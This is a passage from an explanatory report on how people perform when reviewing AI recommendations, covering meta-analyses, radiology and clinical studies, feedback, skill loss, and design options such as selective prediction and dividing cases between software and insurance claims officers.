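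The researchers could then change one feature of the task at a time. They could make the applicants equally good in some pairs and clearly different in others, to see whether people follow the model's recommendation mainly to break ties. They could tell only some reviewers that the model ignores gender, to see whether those reviewers then adjust for gender themselves. To measure carry-over, they could withdraw the recommendations after a day for some reviewers and after several months for others, then keep testing everyone without them. If the reviewers were experienced professionals working on their usual kind of case, the results would also show whether such people can learn biases from recommendations, as Vicente and Matute's participants did in a single experiment.

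## How often the pair falls short, and whether people learn from experience

In several of the experiments above, people and a machine did worse together than the machine alone. A deployer needs to know whether to expect this from its own reviewers, and whether they would improve as they got used to the machine. Experimenters have measured the average result many times, but few have followed people beyond a single session.

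### The average of 106 experiments

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pools 370 results from 106 experiments. The experiments are from January 2020 to June 2023, and each measured how well the person alone, the machine alone and the pair performed. There are more results than experiments because many experimenters tested several versions of a system or scored people in several ways.

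Some experimenters measured accuracy and others measured errors or quality, so the researchers converted every result to one unit, Hedges' g:

g = (pair's average score − comparison's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores,

with a small correction for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. Suppose officers working alone get 80 of 100 test claims right on average, with a standard deviation of 10. If officers with software average 86.4, g is +0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average officer with software then does better than about 74% of officers without it. But if the standard deviation were only 2, a g of +0.64 would mean just 1.3 more correct claims, so g alone can't tell a deployer how many errors it would avoid.

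| Comparison | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of person and machine | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the person was better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the machine was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The hotel-review and bird-picture experiments described earlier fit this pattern.

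The overall average therefore depends on which tasks researchers chose. If the last two rows of the table combine as a simple weighted average, results where the machine was better carried about 69% of the weight in the overall average of −0.23. If they had carried 85%, the average would have been −0.39, even if people used machines exactly as before. A deployer that has tested its reviewers and its software separately should look at the row that matches its case.

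Even that row is a rough guide. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that about 98% of the variation between results comes from real differences between experiments rather than chance, and the features they studied explain only some of those differences.

The comparison with the better of the two is also slightly biased against the pair. Suppose people and a machine are equally good, and an experimenter tests 50 people alone. The pair then has to beat the people's score if they happen to do well, or the machine's score if they do badly. On average this raises the standard by about 0.06 standard deviations, which might explain a little of the −0.23 but very little of the −0.54.

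The true gain over people alone may be lower than +0.64 because of publication bias. Smaller experiments reported larger gains from AI, which can happen when researchers or journals prefer to publish successes. Tests for this bias found no sign of it in the stricter comparison.

Compared with the better of the person or the AI alone, pairs averaged −0.27 on decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options, and +0.19 on creative tasks such as writing. MIT Sloan's press release *Humans and AI* (2024) says pairs were often better than either alone at creative tasks, but the +0.19 rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance. The figure for decisions applies to insurers, courts and banks. In more than 95% of the systems studied, as in theirs, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

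### Whether newer AI changes the result

The experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis are older than today's models, and most didn't use generative AI. But Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern in *AutoAnalysis*, their later work on generative AI, which used an almost entirely different set of experiments.

The pair's shortfall of 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52) comes from only 54 of the 451 experiments, and it shrank to 0.20 when the researchers left out eight experiments with unusual results. AI agents did almost all the work of finding the papers and extracting the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. Because they included only peer-reviewed papers and review takes time, the newest models are probably underrepresented.

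*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which 50 physicians were randomly assigned to work with or without access to a large language model. They had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it, while those who had access to it scored only 2 points higher.

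An hour is a short time to learn when to trust a new tool, so the trial can't show how the same physicians would have used the model after six months.

### Whether people had a chance to learn

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, argue that the 2024 meta-analysis understates how well pairs could perform. They checked whether participants in its 74 studies had any opportunity to learn. In a typical study, people did 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no outcome feedback, meaning they weren't told the right answer after each case. Only 10 of the studies gave outcome feedback in any condition.

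Berger and colleagues compared how well a person and an AI performed together with how well the better of the two performed alone. They broke this comparison down by whether people received feedback and whether the AI explained its output.

| Condition | Results | g | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
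| Explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

When the AI explained its output, results were 0.60 higher with feedback than without it, but the interval for that difference runs from 0 to 0.94. When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that people can make good use of explanations only if they can also find out when the AI was right.

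The idea that feedback helps is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. The most encouraging row contains 24 results from at most 10 studies. None of the researchers randomly assigned people to get feedback, so results may have been better in the studies with feedback for another reason, such as easier tasks. Berger and colleagues adjusted for other features of the studies one at a time, and the direction of the result stayed the same. With so few studies, they could hardly have adjusted for many at once.

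Their comparison could also underestimate learning. Most of the studies with feedback reported only average performance over the whole session, which mixes people's first attempts with their later ones. In three studies with detailed enough data, people learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, but only when they had useful signals about when to trust it.

A session of 30 cases gives people little to learn from, even with perfect feedback. Suppose the insurer's software is right on 95% of claims from hospitals but only 60% of claims from small clinics, and one claim in five comes from a clinic. In 30 claims, an officer sees about six from clinics. There is a 23% chance that the software gets at least five of those six right, and if it does, she will probably conclude that it handles clinics well. After 300 claims, she has seen about 60 from clinics, and the chance that the software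 got at least five-sixths of them right is almost zero.

At work, officers see far more than 300 claims but may never learn the right answers. An officer who wrongly rejects a claim might hear about it months later if the patient appeals, and not at all if the patient gives up. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that feedback helps most when it is prompt and accurate, so a laboratory result from participants who got instant feedback might not apply to claims officers.

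### Whether people had enough information

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can't conclude from poor results that people are biased if even a perfectly rational person couldn't have worked out the best decision from the information provided. That person would need to know the possible outcomes, the available choices, how the researchers score each choice, and how the AI's output relates to the outcomes.

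One review examined 46 recent studies of people making decisions with AI. In 39 of them, the researchers concluded that people had decided badly, but only 10 of those 39 studies gave participants in any condition enough information to work out the best decision.

Hullman and colleagues imagine a study in which people decide whether to book flights. An AI predicts whether each flight will be delayed, and participants lose 50 cents for every delayed flight they book and every punctual one they turn down. The researchers tell participants that the AI is 80% accurate but not how often flights are delayed.

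Suppose the AI is right about 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones. If 100 of 1,000 flights are delayed, it correctly predicts a delay for 80 and wrongly predicts one for 180. Only 31% of the flights it flags will be late, so a participant should still book them unless she has other evidence. If 500 of the 1,000 are delayed, 80% of the flagged flights will be late and she should avoid them. A researcher might describe someone who ignores the flags as averse to algorithms when she has only guessed that delays are rare.

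Hullman and colleagues also distinguish bad decisions from bad luck. Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast gives an 80% chance of rain hasn't made a mistake, even if the day stays dry. Researchers who score decisions only by their outcomes will count some good ones as errors.

Even with the necessary information, people can lose accuracy in four ways. They may start from the wrong base rate, misread the display, combine the evidence badly, or choose the wrong action for what they believe. Each error needs a different correction, and an experimenter who leaves out the base rate can't tell which one occurred.

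This argument undermines many claims about why pairs fall short, but it doesn't change how often they do. People who judged hotel reviews with the machine's help were less accurate than the machine alone, whatever the experimenter had told them. People who review AI recommendations at work often don't know the base rate or how serious each kind of error is either, so a deployer that keeps them equally uninformed should expect similar results.

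More information about the AI's performance might not help much, though. In Kovach and colleagues' experiment with photographs of faces, people who knew the AI's accuracy and hit rates changed their answers in almost the same way as people who didn't know them.

### Physicians who saw every outcome

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether seeing the result of every decision is enough for people to notice a bad recommendation. In two experiments with a total of 223 physicians, each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new treatment and the other half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the treatment and then learned whether the patient recovered.

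The labels did not affect recovery in either experiment. In the first, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the treatment. At the end, physicians rated the treatment's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct ratings were 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

| | "High sensitivity" | "Low sensitivity" |
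|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (105 physicians): patients treated | 89% | 56% |
| Experiment 1: effectiveness rating (correct: 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Experiment 2 (118 physicians): patients treated | 78% | 37% |
| Experiment 2: effectiveness rating (correct: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The physicians followed the labels, even though they saw every outcome. In the first experiment, the average physician left about 13 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients untreated. If those 13 had received the treatment, about seven more of them would have recovered.

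At these treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients would recover, compared with 14 of the others, because the physician had treated more of the "high sensitivity" group. Anyone who only counted recoveries would conclude that the AI had classified the patients well.

A careful physician could have compared treated and untreated patients within each group, but physicians in the first experiment typically left only three "high sensitivity" patients each untreated. That is too few to estimate how often such patients recover on their own, so the experiment is weak evidence that physicians ignored what they saw.

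The physicians' error in the second experiment is harder to excuse, because the average physician treated about 35 patients and left about 25 untreated, and both groups recovered equally often. Physicians still rated the useless treatment at 67.6 for "high sensitivity" patients. Both this rating and the 69.5 in the first experiment are close to 70%, the share of treated patients who recovered. Perhaps many physicians did learn from the feedback but drew the wrong conclusion, because they judged the treatment by how often treated patients recovered, without subtracting the recoveries that would have happened anyway.

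In the first experiment, physicians who considered the AI reliable didn't treat patients significantly differently from those who doubted it. Vinas and colleagues had expected trust to matter, and they suggest that people's stated attitudes may differ from the ones that guide their behaviour.

The task was far from normal practice because physicians had no medical history, knew nothing about the disease, and weren't told whether the AI had passed any tests. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following an official classification may be sensible in that situation, since physicians learn to follow protocols unless they have a strong reason not to. The experiments also had no group without labels, so they can't show how much of the error in the ratings would have occurred anyway.

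### Lung scans over twelve years

Records of real work cover much longer periods than experiments do. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied 117,063 lung scans that 389 radiologists read between 2012 and 2024. At different times between August 2019 and July 2022, eight hospital sites introduced an AI that detects blood clots. When the AI detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and displayed an orange alert. The radiologist still made the diagnosis.

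Radiologists accepted 97% of the AI's negative results and 84% of its alerts. The share of alerts they rejected fell from 30% to 12%. Whether this was an improvement depends on how many alerts were right, which is unclear from the record.

When radiologists reject fewer of an AI's alerts, they could be making fewer mistakes or more, depending on how many of the alerts are right. Suppose the AI produces 1,000 alerts a year and rejections fall from 300 to 120. If 900 of the alerts are right, radiologists who reject 300 must wrongly reject at least 200, while those who reject 120 could wrongly reject as few as 20. If only 700 are right, radiologists who reject 300 could be right every time, while those who reject 120 must accept at least 180 false alarms.

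If radiologists had started to accept many more alerts without changing anything else, the share of scans on which they diagnosed a clot should have risen by about 2 percentage points between the first year and the second. But that share varied between 7% and 14% from month to month, so a rise of 2 points would be hard to see. Overall, the share was 10.1% before the AI and 10.3% with it.

Follow-up scans offer a partial check on whether radiologists were right to reject an alert. Among patients with a rejected alert who had another scan within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI agreed in 65% of cases that there was no clot and in 31% that there was one. These percentages appear to describe only 26 patients. Doctors don't choose patients for a second scan at random, and clots can form or dissolve between scans.

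The group of radiologists also changed, with 309 in the record from before the AI arrived and 187 from afterwards, so some of the fall in rejections could come from different people rather than from people changing their minds. The developer improved the software's display over the same years, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say hospitals may have encouraged radiologists to agree with the AI to avoid missed diagnoses and lawsuits.

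Radiologists' rejection rates at first became more alike, as they should have if everyone had learned the same lesson about the AI, but they later diverged again. Among those who disagreed with the AI most (the 95th percentile), the rate fell from about 65% of alerts when the AI arrived to 30% two years later, then rose to about 50% by the fifth year. More experienced radiologists didn't agree with the AI significantly more or less often than their colleagues.

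Rates for individual radiologists are unreliable, however, because alerts were rare. The AI flagged about 6,700 scans, an average of 36 per radiologist over several years. A radiologist could use this system for years and still have little evidence about when it was wrong.

Radiologists who looked at the AI's evidence for about a quarter of its alerts agreed with it most, accepting 91% of alerts. Those who looked least often and those who looked most often both accepted 81%. The researchers suggest that those who rarely looked were relying on their own judgement, while those who looked often were finding reasons to disagree. A hospital that measured only agreement could not tell these two groups apart.

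This record is descriptive, so it can't show what the AI caused. The researchers plan to estimate the AI's effects on accuracy and patients' health using its staggered introduction and the nearly random assignment of patients to radiologists.

The randomised Dane County bail trial provides stronger evidence about cause and effect. Researchers found no change in the share of wrong decisions when the judge received the tool's recommendations. But only one judge took part, so the trial can't establish whether judges in general learn to use such a tool.

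### Loss of skill

People who use a machine for years might get worse at working without it. An officer who relies on software to find gaps in treatment records gets less practice at finding them herself. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that their pooled results for generative AI don't establish how working with it affects learning or the retention of skills. They cite research by Bastani and colleagues on high-school mathematics, which found that generative AI without safeguards can harm learning. That finding is about students acquiring a skill, so it may not apply to experts who already have one.

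In experiments by von Felten and colleagues and by Vicente and Matute, people picked up a machine's bias, which shows that a machine can quickly change people's own judgement. But neither team followed experienced professionals over months of ordinary work.

A deployer could easily miss a loss of skill or mistake it for success. Suppose an insurer's claims officers are right on 92% of claims without software and 94% with it. Two years later, the same officers are still right on 94% with the software, but only 88% without it. A new comparison would show the software adding 6 percentage points instead of 2. The insurer might conclude that its officers had learned to use the software better, although their decisions with it were no more accurate than before.

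The loss of skill would matter when the software failed or the insurer wanted to stop using it. It would matter every day if officers needed the same skill to catch the software's errors. To detect the loss, the insurer would have to compare officers' unaided accuracy over time with that of colleagues who had never used the software, because harder claims could lower everyone's score.

### What a field study would need

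Researchers would have to follow reviewers through at least two years of ordinary work to find out whether poor results persist, because the radiologists' rejection rates were still changing in the second year. They could randomly assign an insurer's officers to work with or without recommendations and, within each group, with or without regular feedback. The study would need officers who get feedback but no recommendations, because feedback might make people better at judging claims without making them better at using software.

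Before the study began, every officer would learn how common bad claims are and how the insurer weighs each kind of error. Officers who receive recommendations would also learn how often the software is right on each type of claim. This would answer Hullman and colleagues' objection, because an officer who then decided badly would have had the information to do better.

Researchers would also need the right answers for a random sample of all claims, including those that officers rejected and those where they agreed with the software. An independent review could provide them, as in the joint test. The lung-scan record has no such check.

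The feedback should come from the same sample. If officers heard only about claims that patients appealed, they could draw false conclusions from their own decisions, as the physicians may have done. A monthly summary could show each officer how often she was right when she followed the software and when she overruled it, separately for hospitals and small clinics.

Every few months, all the officers would judge some closed claims without recommendations. If only those who normally used the software got worse, that would be evidence that they had lost skill. The researchers would also compare each group with the software alone at every stage.

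Such a study would have to be large. By the formula for the insurer's test, detecting whether feedback raises the accuracy of officers with recommendations from 90% to 92% takes about 3,200 independent decisions with feedback and 3,200 without. If the researchers reviewed 100 claims from each officer and assumed the same modest correlation among each officer's decisions as before, they would need about 95 officers in each of these two groups. To detect whether feedback helps officers with recommendations 2 percentage points more than it helps officers without them, they would need about 180 officers in each of the four groups, or more than 700 in total. Few deployers have that many reviewers doing the same work, so several would probably have to run the study together.

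The researchers should compare the first months with the last, because an average over two years would hide any learning. If officers with recommendations became more accurate only when they got feedback, much of the shortfall in earlier experiments could have occurred because people had no chance to learn. If the officers followed the software more often each month without becoming more accurate, they would be deferring to it rather than learning when to trust it.

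## What to change when the pair does worse than the machine or the person alone

In the insurer's joint test, officers with recommendations decided 898 of 1,000 claims correctly, compared with 920 for officers alone and 900 for the software alone. The insurer could redesign the recommendation, divide the claims between the software and the officers, stop using the software, or let the software decide everything. The best choice depends on which claims the pair gets wrong that the officers or the software alone would get right. The insurer has to test any change it makes, because some remedies reduce one kind of error without reducing another.

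### More time when the machine is unsure

Moving away from an AI's recommendation takes effort, so people might do it more often when they have more time. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, asked 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass a class, given an AI's prediction and facts such as absences and past failures. In eight of the 36 cases, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction. People rejected 48% of these reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds per case and 67% when they had 25 seconds.

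An insurer can't give every claim more time, but it can move time to the claims where the software's confidence is low. If officers average six minutes per claim and the software has low confidence on 20% of claims, spending four minutes on each of the others leaves 14 minutes for each low-confidence claim.

Rastogi and colleagues tested this policy on 479 people. They trained the AI without three of the facts that people saw, so that people would have something to add. The AI was unsure about half of the 40 cases.

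| Group | Seconds per case | Right, all cases | Right, cases where the AI was unsure and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, equal time | 17.5 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, random time | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, more time when it was unsure | 10 or 25 | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown | 10 or 25 | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Extra time had almost no effect unless people also saw a label showing whether the AI's confidence was low or high. Nobody saw the labels without the change in timing, so the labels alone may have caused the effect. Overall accuracy barely changed. People who got the extra time without the labels followed the AI's confident predictions 84% of the time, compared with about 88% in the groups with equal or random time. The researchers suspect that spending longer on only the AI's weakest predictions made the AI look worse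 than it was.

The AI was right 60% of the time overall and 70% of the time when its confidence was high, which implies about 50% when its confidence was low. On a pass-or-fail question, that is no better than a coin toss. A deployer with software like this has little reason to show the low-confidence predictions.

### Recording the reviewer's answer first

A recommendation can't influence an answer that the officer has already recorded. Rastogi and colleagues cite work by Park and colleagues (2019) in which people have to deliberate before they see the AI's prediction. Their own results show how much accuracy people can lose with the AI, since people alone were right on 62% of the cases in the table's last column and no group with the AI exceeded 44%.

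Recording an answer doesn't stop the officer from abandoning it. The West Point cadets answered before they saw any advice, and some still switched to a wrong answer. The insurer gets more from the officer's first answer by using it directly. In the joint test, the officers' unaided answers matched the software's on 854 claims, and 837 of those shared answers were right. The insurer could accept the shared answers and send the other 146 claims to a second officer who sees neither answer. If she is right on 80% of them, about 954 of the 1,000 claims will be decided correctly. She has to be right on more than 57% for this arrangement to beat one officer working alone.

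The second officer will find the disputed claims harder than average, so the insurer should measure her accuracy on those claims. It should also compare officers' first answers with their baseline, because an officer who knows that a recommendation is coming may put less work into her own answer.

### Matching the machine's errors to the reviewer's strengths

A developer can usually make software flag more or fewer cases by moving its threshold. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people do better when the software's mistakes are the kind they can easily spot. The 58 volunteers already played an online game in which people watch videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and decide whether the blood is flowing or has stalled. Working alone, they recognised 75% of flowing vessels but only 57% of stalled ones.

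The researchers simulated three assistants. Half of the videos showed stalled vessels, and each assistant was right on 75% of the videos. The balanced assistant recognised 75% of each type. The cautious assistant recognised 95% of stalled vessels and 55% of flowing ones, so most of its errors were false alarms. The third had the opposite rates, so most of its errors were missed stalls.

Volunteers improved from 66% to 73% on average. They reached 77% with the cautious assistant and 72% with each of the others, but the differences between assistants were not statistically significant. Volunteers did seem to catch the cautious assistant's false alarms more easily, accepting about a third of its wrong recommendations, compared with about half of those from the assistant that missed stalls. Yet most volunteers, whichever assistant they had, thought it made both kinds of error equally often.

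| Volunteers' skill | Alone | With an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Low (16 people) | 51% | 67% |
| Middle (33) | 68% | 74% |
| High (9) | 88% | 88% |

Tuning most clearly helped the middle group, where people with the cautious assistant improved from 70% to 80%, though that result is based on eight people.

The advantage also depends on how common stalls are. In the real game, players see four flowing vessels for every stalled one. If volunteers kept the same recognition rates at that ratio, they would be right on about 79% of videos with either the cautious assistant or the one that missed stalls. A deployer should therefore test its tuning on the mixture of cases it receives. An insurer whose officers approve too many bad claims but rarely reject good ones might compare its current software with a version that flags more claims. It should count wrong rejections separately, since the extra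 flags could also make officers more willing to reject a claim.

### Explanations and warnings

Seeing a bad reason for a recommendation might alert an officer that the recommendation is bad. But explanations can also just make a recommendation more persuasive. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, cite an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people accepted more of an AI's recommendations when it explained them, but their decisions were no more accurate.

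Daish and colleagues tried a different kind of explanation, a chart meant to show how strongly the AI favoured one ethnic group and which facts contributed to that bias. They asked 48 members of the US public to grant or deny parole to fictional candidates based on real criminal records. Each participant made decisions without the AI, with its recommendations, and with both recommendations and charts, in varying order. The recommendations were right exactly half the time and the charts came from random numbers, so neither contained useful information.

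| | Alone | With AI | With AI and charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Gap in accuracy between Black and white candidates (points) | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Gap in accuracy between men and women (points) | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Usability score (out of 100) | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

The gaps more than halved while accuracy stayed the same. Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer, but a simpler explanation is that people made different numbers of decisions in different conditions. The researchers counted a gap in either direction as positive, so chance errors widen the average gap, especially when each person makes few decisions. Someone with no racial bias who is right 60% of the time would show an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32, and the reported racial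 gaps are close to these figures. The researchers say they found no significant effect of the unequal numbers in a simulation they ran beforehand, but a fair test would give every condition the same number of decisions.

The charts also appeared to raise the share of parole denials that were correct, from 45% when people decided alone to 63%. But the 45% is an average of individual scores, some of which probably rest on very few denials. Taken together, more than half of the denials people made alone must have been correct, because half the candidates went on to reoffend and people deciding alone were right on 60% of all cases.

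A short warning that the system can make errors is easier to add than a chart. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), people chose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. They checked its recommendations more thoroughly if they had read that the system could make errors, but not if they had read that they were responsible for the decision. People who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants. However, the European Commission's experiment with HR and banking professionals showed that warnings don't always work.

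### Showing a recommendation only when it is likely to help

In selective prediction, software withholds recommendations that may do harm, usually those it is unsure about, and tells the reviewer to decide alone. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people then decide as well as they would have without any AI.

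Researchers recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states and gave them written cases based on 45 hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease can cause this condition, alone or together, and each has its own treatment. An AI gave a separate score for each cause. Every clinician worked through three cases without the AI and then six with it. For 125 clinicians, the AI showed every score. For the other 134, it replaced some scores with a message that it deferred to the clinician. These clinicians first had to confirm they understood that a missing score did not mean the AI had ruled the condition out.

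The researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold. They withheld all the wrong scores and a few right ones, which made up about 11% of the withheld scores. In real use, the true diagnosis isn't known in advance, so this was close to a best case. The table covers only the conditions whose scores the researchers withheld or would have withheld.

| | No AI | Scores shown | Scores withheld |
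|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the scores returned unneeded treatment to its original level but did not reduce missed treatment. With the scores withheld, 42 of every 100 patients who needed a treatment would go without it, compared with 31 if the clinicians had no AI. Jabbour and colleagues note that missing a treatment may harm these patients more than giving an unneeded one. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would see a partial recovery, from 50% to 55%, and the remaining gap to 62% was not statistically significant.

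The clinicians may have taken a missing score as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had confirmed that a missing score didn't mean that. Or the conditions with scores may have come to mind more easily.

A missing recommendation can also be informative. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are bad. The software recommends rejecting 50 claims, of which 45 are bad, and approving 750, of which 15 are bad. It shows nothing for the other 200, of which 40 are bad. A claim with no recommendation has a 20% chance of being bad, twice the base rate. An officer who takes the blank to mean that nothing is suspicious becomes less careful with claims that need extra scrutiny.

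Experience with decision-support tools might help. Withholding scores raised missed treatments by 2 points among clinicians who had used such tools before, compared with 13 among the others. But the researchers did not test this difference for significance, and the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians. All the clinicians saw the cases without AI first, so practice or tiredness could explain some of the changes from the baseline.

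A deployer that wants to try selective prediction, where the software withholds some recommendations, needs three randomly assigned groups. One sees no recommendations, one sees all of them, and one sees only those the software doesn't withhold. The deployer should count false positives and false negatives in each group. It could add a fourth group that receives the withheld cases in a separate batch with no sign of the software, to test whether seeing a blank in place of a recommendation causes the additional errors.

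### Dividing the cases

The insurer could also let the software decide the claims on which it is reliably better and have officers decide the rest alone. Nobody then has to judge when to trust a recommendation. Suppose the software is confident about 700 of the 1,000 claims in the joint test and is reliably better on those. It would decide the 700, and officers would decide the other 300.

| | Software confident (700 claims) | Software unsure (300 claims) | Total right |
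|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 680 | 220 | 900 |
| Officers alone | 650 | 270 | 920 |
| Divided | 680 (software) | 270 (officers) | 950 |

The division is more accurate than either the officers or the software alone, and officers read 300 files instead of 1,000. It requires a confidence score that identifies the claims the software gets right and a baseline study that measures officers on the same claims, because software that is 97% accurate on easy claims is no help if officers are 99% accurate on them.

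According to Jabbour and colleagues, researchers have mostly evaluated this kind of arrangement by simulation. They collect separate decisions from people and from an AI, then calculate what dividing the cases between them would have achieved, as the table does. The calculation assumes that people decide the remaining cases exactly as they would have without the AI, but the clinicians did not. If the officers' accuracy on the 300 uncertain claims fell by 7 points, as the clinicians' did, the total would be 929. If it fell from 90% to 80%, the division would do no better than the officers alone.

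Nobody will see the software's errors on the 700 claims unless the insurer looks for them. If 100 of those claims came from a new type of clinic and the software had high confidence but only 60% accuracy on them, the total number of correct decisions would fall by about 37. Officers should also decide a random sample of the software's claims without knowing its answers. The insurer should also check whose claims go to the software and whose go to officers. If the software has low confidence mainly on rural patients' claims, those patients will wait longer and be the most affected by officers' biases.

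A deployer can divide cases by the kind of decision instead of by confidence. Medicare's WISeR pilot, for example, automates approvals and has people review refusals.

Before it relies on any division of work, the insurer could try it on a random half of incoming claims and have officers decide the rest without the AI's recommendations. Independent reviewers would then check samples from both halves.

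### Shortlists

Software can also shortlist the options and leave the final choice to a person, as when it passes a recruiter the best few of 200 applicants. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) analyzes shortlists mathematically. In its main model, the software and the person each rank the options with random errors, and large errors are less likely than small ones.

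Suppose there are three applicants, and the software and the recruiter would each rank the best one first 67% of the time alone. The software passes its top two to the recruiter, who picks one. If her ranking is independent of the software's, she has a 69% chance of picking the best applicant under the model. The software drops the best applicant 9% of the time, but it also removes weaker applicants whom she would have wrongly preferred.

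If she sees the two names in order and treats that order as the truth, departing from it only by mistake, the chance falls to 55%, which is worse than letting the software choose. Her departures add no information, and because the software's first choice is usually right, they are more likely to do harm than good. Donahue and colleagues prove that in this model, complete reliance on the software's order always makes the joint choice worse than the software's own, however accurate she or the software is.

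In the model's three-option case, shortlists help mainly when the person is somewhat better than the software. When the software is even slightly better, a shortlist of two rarely beats the software alone. These results come from theory and simulation, so they can't show how strongly real recruiters rely on a list's order.

An employer can test whether the software's ranking influences recruiters by showing some of them the shortlist in ranked order and others the same names shuffled, without scores. If recruiters pick the software's top candidate much more often from the ranked list, the ranking is influencing them and the employer should hide it. The employer can also add a few applicants whom the software left out, because recruiters can't correct a bias against a group they never see. If recruiters often choose these applicants, the shortlist is too short or the software is removing good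 people.

### Removing the machine

The insurer would get 22 more claims right per 1,000 by switching the recommendations off. This is the obvious choice when reviewers are better alone and no redesign closes the gap. It may also suit some reviewers and not others. In the blood-vessel experiment, the nine best volunteers scored 88% with or without an assistant.

Saving time can justify keeping software that doesn't improve accuracy. In the student experiment, the best group with the AI was only as accurate as people working alone, but it averaged 17.5 seconds per case instead of 25. Rastogi and colleagues didn't test people working alone at the shorter time, so they can't say whether the AI made the saving possible.

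After the change, the insurer should check whether officers have kept any bias they learned from the software. It can also keep running the software without showing officers its recommendations, and use it to select decisions for review.

### Removing the reviewer

Where the machine is clearly better, a reviewer who can overrule it tends to make the results worse, as happened with the hotel reviews. In the blood-vessel experiment, the 16 weakest volunteers improved by 16 points with an assistant but still scored 8 points below the assistant itself. Software is also more consistent than people, and patients don't have to wait for an officer to become free.

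An officer may know things the software doesn't. The insurer can check this with decisions that officers made alone. Suppose the software gave 200 claims the same 70% chance of being bad. Officers rejected 120 of them, of which 96 (80%) were bad, and approved 80, of which 44 (55%) were bad. The officers therefore knew something that the score left out. If the two percentages had been equal, their extra information would have added nothing. If it does add something, the insurer can try to record it in a form the software can use before concluding that an officer has to make the decision.

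The software can also get worse as conditions change, and reviewers may not notice. In the first student experiment, participants practised with an AI that was right 85% of the time. In the test that followed, it was wrong on about a quarter of the predictions that the researchers hadn't reversed, but participants rejected only about a tenth of those predictions. Random checks are a more reliable way to detect a decline. If officers and an independent panel check 1,000 of the software's decisions a year and it is usually 90% accurate, they should find about 100 errors. Finding 130 would suggest that the software has got worse, because that many would rarely occur by chance.

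Officers can hear appeals without reviewing every claim beforehand, but only if they still know how to judge a claim. Deciding the claims picked for random checks would keep them in practice.

Responsibility is a weaker reason to keep a reviewer on every case than it seems. In the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, reminding people of their responsibility did not make them check more. An insurer could instead hold a named manager responsible for the software's threshold and error rate. The law may not allow the insurer to decide cases without a reviewer, since Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects. But Kupfer and colleagues cite legal scholars who argue that passive approval by a person isn't enough, so a reviewer who approves recommendations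 without checking them may not satisfy the law either.

The strongest objection to judging by accuracy alone is that it ignores how harmful each error is and whom it affects. Suppose software makes 60 errors in 1,000 claims, of which 45 are wrong rejections, while officers make 80 errors, of which 20 are wrong rejections. If a wrong rejection is three times as bad as a wrong payment, the software's weighted total is 150 and the officers' is 120, so the software does more harm despite making fewer errors. Harm to one group of patients can also increase while the average result improves.

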